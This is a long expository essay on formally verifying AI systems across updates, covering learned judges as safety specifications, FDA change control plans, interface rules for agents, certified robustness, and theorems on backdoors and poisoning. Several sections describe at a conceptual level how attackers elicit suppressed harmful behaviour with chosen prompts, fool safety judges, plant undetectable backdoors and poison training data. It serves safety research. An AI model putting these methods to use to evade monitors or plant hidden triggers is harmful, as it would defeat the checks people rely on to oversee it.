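The simplest substitute is a set of examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless. A certificate can bound how often a network disagrees with the labels, as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' boxes did for hateful comments. But the labels cover only the collected examples, so developers usually assess new text with a judge, a model that predicts how the annotators would have labelled it. BEAVER's toxicity test uses the classifier Detoxify as its judge.

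A proof that uses a second network as a judge establishes that the language model rarely writes an answer the judge scores badly. The judge's mistakes determine what this implies about harm. In 2024 Patrick Chao and colleagues measured such mistakes for JailbreakBench, a benchmark of attacks on language models. Three experts labelled 300 answers, and the majority verdict counted as correct. The experts agreed about 95% of the time. Llama Guard and its successor are classifiers that Meta built to screen conversations, while the other two judges in the table are general models with instructions for judging.

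| Judge | Agreement with the majority | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 5.5% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 10.9% | 13.2% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 60.9% | 9.0% |

These judges are old and the sample was small (5.5% is 6 of 110 answers), so the figures are at best a rough guide to what a current judge would do.

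Suppose a verifier proves that the judge flags at most 1% of a model's answers. If the judge misses a fraction m of the harmful ones, the true share of harmful answers is at most

1% / (1 − m).

This is 1.06% with Llama-3-70B's miss rate and 2.6% with Llama Guard's, so even a poor judge would give a useful limit if its miss rate carried over to the model in question.

The judge's measured miss rate may not carry over to other answers, especially after an update, because it is an average over the answers in one test. Fine-tuning can change a model's wording, its language or the subjects it will discuss. If the new model's harmful answers are mostly of a kind that the judge misses 90% of the time, the limit rises to 10%. This is more likely if a developer uses the judge to train the model, because the training rewards a harmful answer that the judge misses as much as a harmless one. An attacker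 can also search for such answers.

Disagreement between people also limits the method. If two annotators give different verdicts on 5% of answers, any rule must contradict at least one of them on each of those answers, so its disagreement rate with one of the annotators is at least 2.5%.

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando et al., 2025) argues that problems became less clearly defined when researchers moved from small classifiers to language models. Anyone can check whether an attack on an image classifier succeeded, because the attack only has to change the label through a small enough change to the pixels. An attack on a language model succeeds if the answer is harmful, and researchers can disagree about that. Fixing one judge makes the specification exact, but the judge's parameters then become part of the specification. A proof that a model passes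 one judge does not show that it would pass another. Similarly, Scrivens's 50-prompt oracle rejected a model that had passed a check with ten prompts.

Judges are most useful where experts largely agree and the question is narrow, such as whether an answer contains an insult. They provide much weaker evidence about rare and serious harms, because a test set may contain few or no examples of them.

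### No worse than the old model

A developer can also require the updated network to be no worse than the old one. Let s be a score for which higher means worse, and let τ be a tolerance. The specification is

s(f′(x)) ≤ s(f(x)) + τ for every x in D.

This limits change in one direction only, unlike ε-equivalence. In the two-neuron network, low outputs are bad, so we can set s = −y and τ = 0.1. Raising the weight on h1 from 1 to 1.1 lowers the output by at most 0.1, so it passes. Replacing the last line with y′ = 10·h2 changes the output far more but also passes, because y′ − y = 9·h2 + h1 is never negative.

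This example doesn't need a limit such as −0.5, but someone still had to decide that low outputs are worse. For a language model, s would have to score answers to millions of different requests without being affected by the changes the developer wants. Deciding which of two answers is worse is probably easier than deciding whether either is harmful, but it is still a judgement about harm, and in practice a learned judge would have to make it.

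As with equivalence, the old model's faults carry over, so the method makes most sense when people have good reason to trust the old model, for example because a regulator has already examined it.

### Planned updates to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a working procedure based partly on this idea. A manufacturer applying to sell a medical device containing AI can include a predetermined change control plan. FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. Once FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

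The FDA's guidance includes example scenarios (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). One scenario in the 2024 version involves a hypothetical intensive care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. The plan requires the reduction to be significant and the monitor's sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) to stay within a fixed margin of the original device's.

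FDA's example leaves the numbers blank, but suppose the original monitor detects 95% of emergencies and the margin is 2 percentage points. In the example, the manufacturer compares every update with the original monitor, so sensitivity can't fall below 93%, however many updates there are. If the manufacturer compared each update with the previous one instead, ten updates could lower sensitivity to 75%.

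An average can still hide harm to particular patients. Out of 1,000 emergencies, the original monitor detects 950. An updated one that detects 940 is within the margin, but the original might have detected all 60 that it misses. Requiring the new monitor to detect all 950 that the original did would prevent this, but hardly any retrained network would pass. FDA takes an intermediate approach and recommends that manufacturers consider how a change affects patients grouped by age, sex, ethnicity and severity of disease.

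The table shows how FDA's examples separate changes that a plan covers from changes that would need a new application.

| Hypothetical device | Covered by the plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity inside the margin | A claim that the retrained monitor can predict instability before it begins |
| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Use on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the stated requirements | A version for patients to use themselves |
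| Ventilator settings software | Retraining for a particular group of patients, tested as planned | The same kind of retraining, tested against a different reference standard |

No measurement of the monitor had got worse, but its network had gained an ability that the plan provided no way to test, and the manufacturer wanted to advertise it. The plan included the ventilator's change, but the manufacturer had also replaced the reference standard, the procedure that determines the right answer and so the medical equivalent of the judge.

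All of this relies on testing, so at best it gives an average-case guarantee. The FDA recommends keeping test data separate from training data, and it prefers plans with a small number of specific changes. For updates that software installs automatically, it suggests that manufacturers limit how far those updates can go. A certified region of weights could be one such limit, as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues proposed.

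Other countries may follow. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised a document on how its members could adopt such plans. But the approach requires a device to have a fixed purpose and countable errors. Devices that generate text are harder to regulate this way, and in August 2026 FDA (2026) was still asking for views on how to assess their risks before sale and monitor them afterwards.

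### Forbidden actions at an interface

A rule can also apply to a model's actions rather than its text. An AI agent acts by calling tools, such as programs that send emails, delete files or make payments. An interface rule states which calls are allowed, and a separate program checks each call and blocks any that the rule doesn't allow.

The two-neuron network shows why this is attractive. Add one more step after the output:

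z = −0.5 + ReLU(y + 0.5).

This leaves y unchanged when it is at least −0.5 and otherwise returns −0.5. The specification z ≥ −0.5 now holds for every input and every setting of the weights. When an update raises the weight on h1 to 1.6, the raw output y at (1, 0) is −0.6, and the final output z is −0.5.

This is the only substitute so far that still holds after an arbitrary update, because its proof isn't about the network. The proof requires that every action passes through the checking program, that the program can determine from the call alone whether the rule allows it, and that the program's code is correct. These are claims about ordinary software, where formal verification has a much better record than with large neural networks. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann gives the example of seL4, the formally verified core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attacks by test teams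 on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

Machines that move need a more elaborate safeguard, because blocking an action can itself be dangerous. Ammann describes a system in which a monitor can switch from the main controller to a backup before the main controller does something unsafe. The proof covers the behaviour of all three together. SafeAdapt instead uses its labels of unsafe actions to certify a box of weights, so an update that leaves the box requires a new certificate.

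An interface rule doesn't prevent harm done with permitted actions. Suppose an accounts agent may pay only approved suppliers, and no more than £500 at a time. It could still pay a £500 invoice forty times in a day, paying out £20,000. A daily limit of £2,000 would prevent that, though the checking program would need to be slightly longer to keep a running total. Neither rule would stop a payment of £400 to an approved supplier for goods that never arrived, because the call doesn't show whether the goods arrived.

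Text is the hardest case because even if a model can only send messages to a user, the user or another program may carry out whatever the messages recommend. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues that somebody will ask an advice-only AI system for the best next action in the form of robot commands, and that a simple loop that runs those commands turns the adviser into an agent. Hatfield-Dodds still favours formal verification as one method among several.

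### Rules that forbid too much

A conservative rule, like the strict specification in the previous section, forbids much that is harmless in order to rule out everything harmful.

An assistant that answers questions about housework could be given a rule that it must never name two cleaning products that give off a toxic gas when mixed. A short program can check its answers against a list of such pairs. The rule prevents the assistant from helping someone who wants to make the gas, but also from warning people not to mix bleach with an acidic cleaner.

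Suppose that out of 10,000 questions, 20 come from people who want to make the gas and 1,500 from people whose answer should include such a warning. The rule then blocks 75 useful answers for every harmful one. If one in ten of the 20 would have poisoned somebody, and one in 500 of the people who miss the warning has an accident, the rule prevents two poisonings and causes three accidents.

With these numbers, the rule does more harm than good, even though none of the answers it permits would help anyone make the gas. The rule is conservative only if refusing to answer counts as harmless, but refusing can do harm when people rely on the assistant for warnings. Similarly, an aircraft can't avoid a collision by not choosing a course.

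Stricter rules also leave less room for later training. Tightening the two-neuron network's specification from y ≥ −0.5 to y ≥ −0.2 lowers the limit on the h1 weight from 1.5 to 1.2, so updates that put the weight between those limits now fail verification.

A learned judge can't easily replace a conservative rule. A conservative rule has to catch every harmful answer, and although a developer can set a judge to flag more answers, nobody has proved that a judge catches every harmful one. In the JailbreakBench test, the judge that missed the fewest harmful answers still missed six, and it flagged more than a tenth of the harmless ones.

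Conservative rules work well for products with a narrow job. A clinic's telephone assistant that can only read out appointment times and transfer calls loses little by refusing everything else.

### A world model and a safety specification

The most ambitious substitute is to include the consequences of an action in the proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple and colleagues, calls for a world model, a safety specification that states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification in that model. The verifier produces a proof certificate. *Funded projects*, from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, describes this certificate as an argument, which others can check efficiently, that a controller combined with a world model satisfies its specification.

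Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second. If its brakes slow it by b metres per second every second, it stops within 20²/(2b) metres. If b is always at least 6 in the world model, the car needs at most 33.3 metres, so a controller that always brakes fully with 35 metres to go provably stops in time. On ice, b might be 3, and the car would need 66.7 metres. It would then hit the obstacle even though the proof is correct, because the proof relies on b being at least 6.

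The remedy is to use a conservative world model, which includes everything that might happen in the real world and more. Lowering the limit on b to 3 makes the guarantee hold on ice too, but the car then has to brake 67 metres away even on dry roads. A conservative world model therefore rules out some useful behaviour, just as a conservative rule does.

Ammann suggests that the specification could, for example, set an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. This makes the baseline explicit, which is an advantage over a judge whose baseline is unknown. But a system that does nothing meets this limit, so the specification also has to require useful performance.

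After an update, the proof has to be redone for the new network. The world model and the specification can stay the same unless the world changes or the updated system begins to act in ways the world model doesn't describe.

Hatfield-Dodds objects that this approach only moves the problem, because someone has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort directly on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

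Moving a problem can be worthwhile if that makes it easier to solve. Engineers can measure how well a car brakes on ice and check that assumption separately from the network. The objection is much stronger for a chatbot. A genuine photograph can mislead people when it has the wrong caption, so a world model for misinformation would have to predict who will see an answer, in what setting, and what they will conclude from it. Nobody knows how to build such a model, let alone prove that it errs on the side of caution.

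### The dispute over DNA synthesis

Much of the argument about world models has concerned machines that make DNA to order. Someone could use one to make a dangerous virus, and many have no built-in controls on what they produce. Both *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and *Provably Safe Systems*, a 2023 paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, use these machines as an example of what formal proofs could achieve.

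In its broad form, the proposal requires evidence about the effects of each sequence. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes keeping the risk of harmful applications below a cautious limit. Hatfield-Dodds interprets Tegmark and Omohundro as requiring a proof that the DNA is safe for humans, and says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and Hatfield-Dodds adds that the proof would involve quantum chemistry.

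The modelling problem is severe. A sequence might do harm as the genome of a new virus or after someone inserts it into human cells, and the effects could take years to appear. One of the most advanced simulations of a whole cell, published in 2022, covered 20 minutes in the life of an exceptionally simple bacterium. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Even a perfect simulation would need to start from detailed measurements of a body. In 2024 researchers published a detailed map of about a millionth of a human brain, and the data took up 1.4 petabytes.

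Biologists can make a useful estimate of a new sequence's danger by comparing it with known pathogens, without simulating a whole body. But an estimate falls short of the guarantee promised in the broad proposal.

The narrow form of the proposal involves almost no biology. The machine would be provably unable to make certain pathogens, or would make only sequences digitally signed by an authorised body. That body might keep a database of approved sequences and have a committee examine new ones. If nobody can tell whether a sequence is dangerous, the committee refuses to sign it, and the person who wants it has to show that it is safe. To stop people from bypassing the check, the machine would contain secure hardware that erases its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering.

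This approach meets the objection about modelling by proving a different claim, that the machine makes only signed sequences. That claim remains true even if the committee signs a dangerous sequence by mistake. The committee acts as the safety oracle, and the proof guarantees that every machine running the check makes only what the committee has approved. If the committee reviews fragments one at a time, a customer could later join harmless approved fragments into a dangerous sequence. The claim about tampering concerns a physical device, so it holds only if the sensors behave as their designers assume.

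Hatfield-Dodds's criticism therefore undermines the broad proposal but hardly affects the narrow one, which amounts to an interface rule plus a conservative rule. The narrow proposal suits DNA machines better than it would suit a general-purpose assistant. A laboratory can probably wait for a committee to approve an unusual order, but an assistant's users send millions of new requests a day and expect answers within seconds.

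### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme based on the world-model approach. When it began in 2024, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies the AI's proposed actions.

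The programme has since cancelled the final selection of a team to develop specialised machine learning. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway, and that the selection would more likely than not have ended with no successful team. The £18 million set aside for this work went instead to software tools for modelling and proof. In May 2026, Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, said the programme had also changed because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

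ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, although the existing projects will continue to their scheduled end. The team on one of them interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. The programme's main applications are now in cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight new projects with a total of £22 million in funding, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

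The move to software takes ARIA's programme to a field where the world model is comparatively easy to write. People designed the processor and the programming language, so they can state exactly what each instruction is supposed to do. ARIA (2026) describes the result as a proof that a system's behaviour stays within its specification. ARIA's stated reasons for the move do not include a failure of world models, and Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to energy, transport and medical devices.

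Ammann expects that as AI finds more of the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. The programme therefore funds research on how to help people find hidden assumptions and how groups with different views could agree on an acceptable level of risk.

In November 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and air traffic control. Its specification could be a precise rule about which connections to accept, and the rule would apply equally to a human attacker and to any AI model, before or after an update. Grid operators would still have to decide who may connect and what they may do once connected.

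## How adversarial inputs and hidden triggers limit the guarantee

A firewall's rule covers every connection, including one that an attacker designed to get through. Most guarantees for large language models are weaker because they only bound the failure rate on prompts drawn from a stated distribution, and an attacker's prompts need not come from that distribution.

A model that fails on at most 0.01% of ordinary prompts could still fail on 100,000 out of a billion. Most of these failures may do little damage when they are scattered among ordinary users. But an attacker needs only one prompt that causes a failure, and can reuse it or share it with others.

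### Inputs chosen to cause failure

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes alterations too small to see in an image or hear in a recording that still change the network's output. These alterations take fairly little computation to find, but random noise rarely produces them.

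In the two-neuron network with a weight of 1.6 on h1, the specification y ≥ −0.5 fails only in a thin triangle near x1 = 1, x2 = 0. The triangle covers about 0.3% of the domain, so random inputs rarely land in it. But wherever x1 is greater than x2, the output falls steadily as x1 rises and x2 drops, so anyone who follows the slope down will reach the failing region.

The difference between drawing inputs at random and searching for a failure deliberately grows far larger with more inputs. Suppose a network with 100 inputs fails only when each input lies in a particular tenth of its range. A random draw causes the failure with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But if the output gets steadily worse as each input approaches its tenth, someone who adjusts the inputs one at a time can cause the failure in about 100 steps.

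### What a local certificate covers

Local robustness proofs are worst-case guarantees, so they do hold against an attacker, but only near a particular input. The cheapest kind divides a margin by a Lipschitz constant, as the ball of safe updates did, except that the constant now measures sensitivity to the input. For a classifier with constant L, no change to the input shorter than

(lead of the top score over the next) / (√2·L)

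can change the answer. If L is known, running the network once is enough to calculate this distance.

The original two-neuron network has a single output, so the √2 factor isn't needed, and its Lipschitz constant is 2. At (1, 0) the output is 0, which is 0.5 above the limit, so no input within 0.5/2 = 0.25 of that point violates the specification. This radius is exact, because the output at (1, −0.25) is −0.5, which is the limit. The certificate doesn't cover the failure at x2 = −1, which is four times as far from (1, 0).

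Brau and colleagues also point out that such a certificate proves that an answer is stable but not that it is correct. If a language model complies with a harmful request, a robustness proof around that request would prove that the model also complies with slight variations of it.

The bigger problem for language is that small changes to the wording are the wrong thing to certify. "How do I get back into my account?" and "I've forgotten my password" have almost no words in common, but they call for the same help. Suppose a certificate covers every way of replacing up to two tokens in a twelve-token request. It then covers more than a trillion texts, but only about one in 10⁵⁰ of all texts of that length. Nearly all the texts it leaves out are gibberish, but they include most of the ways to rephrase the request.

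Certifying a larger neighbourhood doesn't help, because any neighbourhood large enough to contain the rephrasings of a request would also contain requests that deserve the opposite response. For example, "How do I prevent a kitchen fire?" and "How do I start a kitchen fire?" differ by one word but call for different answers. A good model would not treat all the requests in the neighbourhood alike, so it could not be certified as doing so. Certification requires a measure of distance based on meaning, and nobody has a formal one.

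### Certified accuracy today

Even for images, where distance makes more sense, the certified neighbourhoods are small. Researchers usually report certified robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and provably keeps classifying correctly after any change within a stated distance. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) compares its design with BRONet, a 2025 network that classified 41.2% of images correctly on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs. BRONet's certified accuracy was 29.0%, 19.0% and 12.1% at three increasing distances.

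LipNeXt improves on these results at a much larger scale, with networks of 1 to 2 billion parameters. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, its certified accuracy at distance 1 is up to 8% higher than that of earlier networks of this type. A change of distance 1, spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with values scaled from 0 to 1, alters each value by less than one level out of 255.

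LipNeXt can reach this size because its developers designed it to be certifiable. Training keeps its weight matrices orthogonal, so they preserve the length of any vector they multiply, and the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of 1. An ordinary update would break this orthogonality. If fine-tuning added a matrix of norm 0.1 to each of 50 such layers, the provable constant could rise to 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, and a certificate for the same margin would cover less than a hundredth of the original distance.

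Randomized smoothing, the main alternative, adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes a majority vote of the network's predictions. Its guarantee is probabilistic and covers fewer inputs as the allowed change grows. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that a method from 2020 certified 69.8% of CIFAR-10 images at a distance of 0.5 and 29.2% at 3.0, where distance is the sum of the changes to all pixel values. Attacking a network tests its robustness without proving it, and the best robustness measured this way on CIFAR-10 is 74%, according to Brau and colleagues.

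Certification is less advanced for transformers. The sensitivity of attention grows with the size of the input and has no upper limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those for convolutional image networks.

### Behaviour made rarer but not removed

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, making harmful answers rare does not protect against attackers, because some prompt will bring the behaviour back however rare it has become.

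They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved. A scoring function rates every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). Three numbers describe the mixture:

- α is the weight of the badly behaved source before anyone enters a prompt. It must be greater than zero.
- β measures how easy the two sources are to tell apart. It is a lower limit on the relative entropy that each further sentence from the badly behaved source adds, on average.
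- γ is a negative number. The badly behaved source has an average score of at most γ, whatever the prompt.

The theorem states that for any ε above zero, there is a prompt of

(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / β

sentences after which the whole model's average score is below γ + ε.

The reasoning resembles using evidence to update the odds between two hypotheses. Suppose the odds against the badly behaved source start at a million to one, and each sentence of a prompt is ten times as probable under that source as under the other source. After six sentences the odds are even, and after nine they are a thousand to one in favour of bad behaviour.

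The sufficient length depends on the logarithm of α, so making bad behaviour much rarer helps only a little. If training reduces α from 1% to one in a million, the sufficient length for ε = 0.1 roughly doubles. For models in the Llama family, Wolf and colleagues estimate ln(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With ε = 0.1, these figures give lengths of about one to seven sentences.

Two common precautions raise the limit without removing it. A fixed opening instruction to behave well increases the sufficient length in proportion to the instruction's length. Generating n answers and showing the user the best one adds only ln(n)/β sentences, even if the scoring is perfect. With the estimates above, generating 1,000 answers adds at most about 1.4 sentences.

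The theorem assumes that the model contains a source that goes on behaving badly, which is a stronger condition than a positive probability of bad behaviour. A model that ignores its prompt and writes a bad sentence at random once in a million doesn't meet this condition. It will misbehave eventually, but no prompt can make this more likely. Real language models adapt to their context, which makes the assumption more plausible for them, but nobody has proved that any particular model meets it.

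The evidence for the assumption is indirect. Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract the two sources from a real model, so they fine-tuned a separate copy to behave badly and used it as a stand-in. Their prompts brought out the unwanted behaviour in Llama 2 13B Chat within a few sentences, roughly as the theory predicted. But the behaviours they tested were disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, and a model's training may suppress dangerous instructions differently. The scoring function is also idealised, since it assumes that every sentence has a true harm score.

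Finally, the theorem concerns a model with fixed weights whose behaviour only the prompt can change. It doesn't cover a system in which a separate program blocks forbidden actions. For example, the extra step in the previous section stops the two-neuron network's output from falling below −0.5, which removes the behaviour completely and makes α zero. Wolf and colleagues suggest controlling the model's internal activity while it runs. *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of language model theory by Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), still lists the mathematical bounds of safety guarantees among the field's open challenges.

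I would not read the theorem as proof that safe language models are impossible.

 It does undermine one inference, from a low failure rate on ordinary prompts to safety against chosen ones.

### Triggers that no efficient test can find

Unlike adversarial examples, which arise by accident, a backdoor is planted deliberately. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on past applications, but the company may have kept a secret key that lets it control the decision on any application by altering the application very slightly.

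Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such a backdoor can be undetectable in two settings. In the black-box setting, where the bank can run the classifier but not inspect it, the result applies to every classifier. The backdoor relies on a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

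In the white-box setting, the bank also has all the weights and the training data. The result here covers only two kinds of network, both with one hidden layer and randomly drawn weights. The company trains the network exactly as agreed and tampers only with the random numbers. Detecting the tampering would require solving lattice problems for one kind of network and a statistical problem called sparse PCA for the other. Researchers believe both are hard, and lattice problems underlie much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers.

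Every input to a backdoored network has a nearby altered version that gets a different answer, so a sound verifier never proves the network robust at that distance. If an efficient, sound verifier could prove robustness for half of the honestly trained networks, anyone could use it to help tell them apart from backdoored ones, which would contradict the white-box undetectability result. An efficient, sound verifier must therefore fail to prove robustness for almost all honestly trained networks too.

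Later training may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network so that it computes the same function even after any single weight is changed. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how that weight alone affects the error, so the gradients are all zero and training changes nothing, whatever the new data. Difference verification doesn't help either, since an updated network that is equivalent to a backdoored one keeps the backdoor. An update can also switch a backdoor on, as Evans and Tanner showed with compression.

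### How far the undetectability results reach

These results don't show that today's language models contain undetectable backdoors, or that anyone could easily plant one. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the 2022 white-box proof needs weights from a known random distribution, while the weights of a pre-trained model follow no known formula. Another construction covers arbitrary networks, including language models, but relies on a form of program scrambling that is still impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes language-model backdoors that no efficient search can trigger, even with access to the weights, but these aren't fully undetectable in the white-box setting.

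*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the theory of undetectable backdoors to deep networks and to testers with unlimited computing power. The networks it studies take whole numbers as inputs, and a fixed random first layer compresses many inputs into fewer values. The later layers can't magnify or shrink differences too much. The backdoor is a secret list of numbers that someone can add to an input while hardly changing the output, so the network could give nearly the same output for two very different cases.

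Even with unlimited computing power, a verifier can't prove that a network is free of this weakness, because honest networks have it too. There are far more possible inputs than clearly separate outputs of the first layer, so the layer must map some distinct inputs to almost the same output. The trainer of a backdoored network knows which inputs these are, but in an honest network nobody does, and finding them is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

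Bogdanov and colleagues also report that, in one of the 2022 constructions, someone without the key can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor provides. The key therefore gives its holder no real advantage.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this by querying the network at random inputs and using the results to work out the correct output for a suspicious input. The method never relies on the network's own output for that input.

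Suppose the correct output is a straight-line function of one number, and a network is accurate almost everywhere but has a planted error at 50. If the network returns 2 at 20 and 3 at 30, the line through those points gives 5 at 50, whatever the network would have returned there. The real method chooses the points at random, so an attacker can't corrupt them in advance without also ruining the network's general accuracy. It repeats the calculation several times and takes the median.

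The drawback is a loss of precision. In this example, an error of 0.01 at each point can become 0.05 at the point 50. For linear functions of n inputs, the basic method guarantees an error of at most δ on every input if the network's error is at most δ/(20n) on most inputs. The number of queries doesn't depend on n. The 2024 paper has similar results for polynomials, with a larger loss of precision, and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees.

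These methods require the correct answers to follow a simple pattern, at least approximately. The defender must know enough about the world to expect such a pattern, even though they don't have to trust the network. That may be reasonable for some scientific measurements. Nobody has found a comparable pattern for acceptable answers from a language model, so these methods give language models little protection.

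Randomized smoothing requires the defender to know less, but it also gives less protection. It queries the network only near the suspicious input, and an attacker can corrupt that whole neighbourhood. The 2022 paper proves that averaging over noisy copies of the input works against changes much smaller than the noise, so the defender must know how large a change the attacker can make.

### Poisoned updates

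An attacker who can't change the weights may still be able to influence the data used for an update. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the number of malicious documents needed to compromise a model stayed about the same as models grew from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models were trained on more data. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. A developer therefore can't assume that a large amount of clean data will drown out a small amount of bad data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that, in small models, data with little effect by itself can create a backdoor once a developer adds clean data. Screening each part of an update's training data separately can therefore miss the danger.

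Attackers who control only the training data face a limit. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors whose trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels on training examples. Training has to learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant the backdoor this way.

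Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together, but when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance. In practice, the defender needs examples of the trigger, which a careful attacker will try not to reveal. The result also applies only to reconstructing a rule, not to detecting that one exists.

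Poisoned data can't invalidate a certified region of weights. But if the certificate limits only the average failure rate, an update can stay inside the region and still add a trigger that affects too few inputs to raise the average above the limit. A certificate based on a sample has the same weakness if the sample contains no triggers, and the sampling trap makes it worse.

### Judges have adversarial inputs too

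When a learned judge serves as the specification, an attacker can exploit the judge as well as the model being verified. A harmful answer that the judge wrongly accepts meets the specification, so even a perfect worst-case proof would not rule it out.

Suppose the true limit for the two-neuron network is −0.5, but a judge trained on examples has learned to flag only outputs below −0.55. If an update raises the weight on h1 to 1.54, the lowest output is −0.54, so a verifier can prove that the judge never flags the network. The judge is right on more than 99.9% of the domain, but the output at (1, 0) violates the true limit, and an attacker would choose that input.

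For text, the judge is wrong about far more inputs. A judge that misjudged only one in a trillion of the possible 32-token answers would still misjudge more than 10¹⁵³ of them. A user can choose prompts that influence what the model writes, even though they can't send text to the judge directly.

Certifying the judge's robustness would help only against small changes to answers it already classifies correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues' black-box result also applies to judges, because a judge is a classifier. A developer who gets a judge from an untrusted source can't rule out a backdoor by testing it. Exact tests, such as a search for email addresses on a fixed list, don't have these weaknesses, but they cover much less.

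### The network that actually runs

Nearly all the proofs so far concern a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that these rounding errors can invalidate a verifier's guarantee.

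The order of a calculation can affect its result, as can its precision. In exact arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1. In 32-bit floating point, working from left to right gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 has too many digits and rounds back to 2²⁴. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives the correct answer. Graphics processors split long sums among many units and may add the parts in a different order each time, so the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same input.

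Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that a verifier can be sound for a network computed with exact arithmetic but unsound for the deployed network, whose calculations are rounded. They also built networks whose behaviour depended on the precision or order of the calculations, and these misled every verifier they tested. More precise arithmetic in the verifier doesn't solve this, because the verifier would still be analysing the exact network instead of the deployed one. Moving a model to different hardware can also change its behaviour without changing its weights, so a check that looks only for parameter updates would miss the change.

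In an ordinary small network, the margin is usually larger than the rounding error. The two-neuron network's margin of 0.5 is millions of times larger than its rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic. Rounding is most dangerous when the margin is tiny, the network is very deep, or somebody has designed the network to exploit rounding.

A verifier can account for rounding in its proof by subtracting the largest possible rounding error from the margin. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) reports rounding errors that invalidated certificates from a formally verified certifier, and uses this method to account for them. The method takes milliseconds per input and gives useful certificates for image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic, which is common for large language models, the possible rounding error is so large that the method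 can't certify anything. Many chips multiply 16-bit numbers but add the results in 32 bits, and modelling this more accurately might make useful certificates possible.

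## Whether specification is the main obstacle

Engineers know how to work on rounding error. They can bound it and subtract it from the margin. Nobody has a comparable method for writing down what "harmful" means, which suggests an argument that specification is what really holds verification back:

1. A proof covers only what its specification states.
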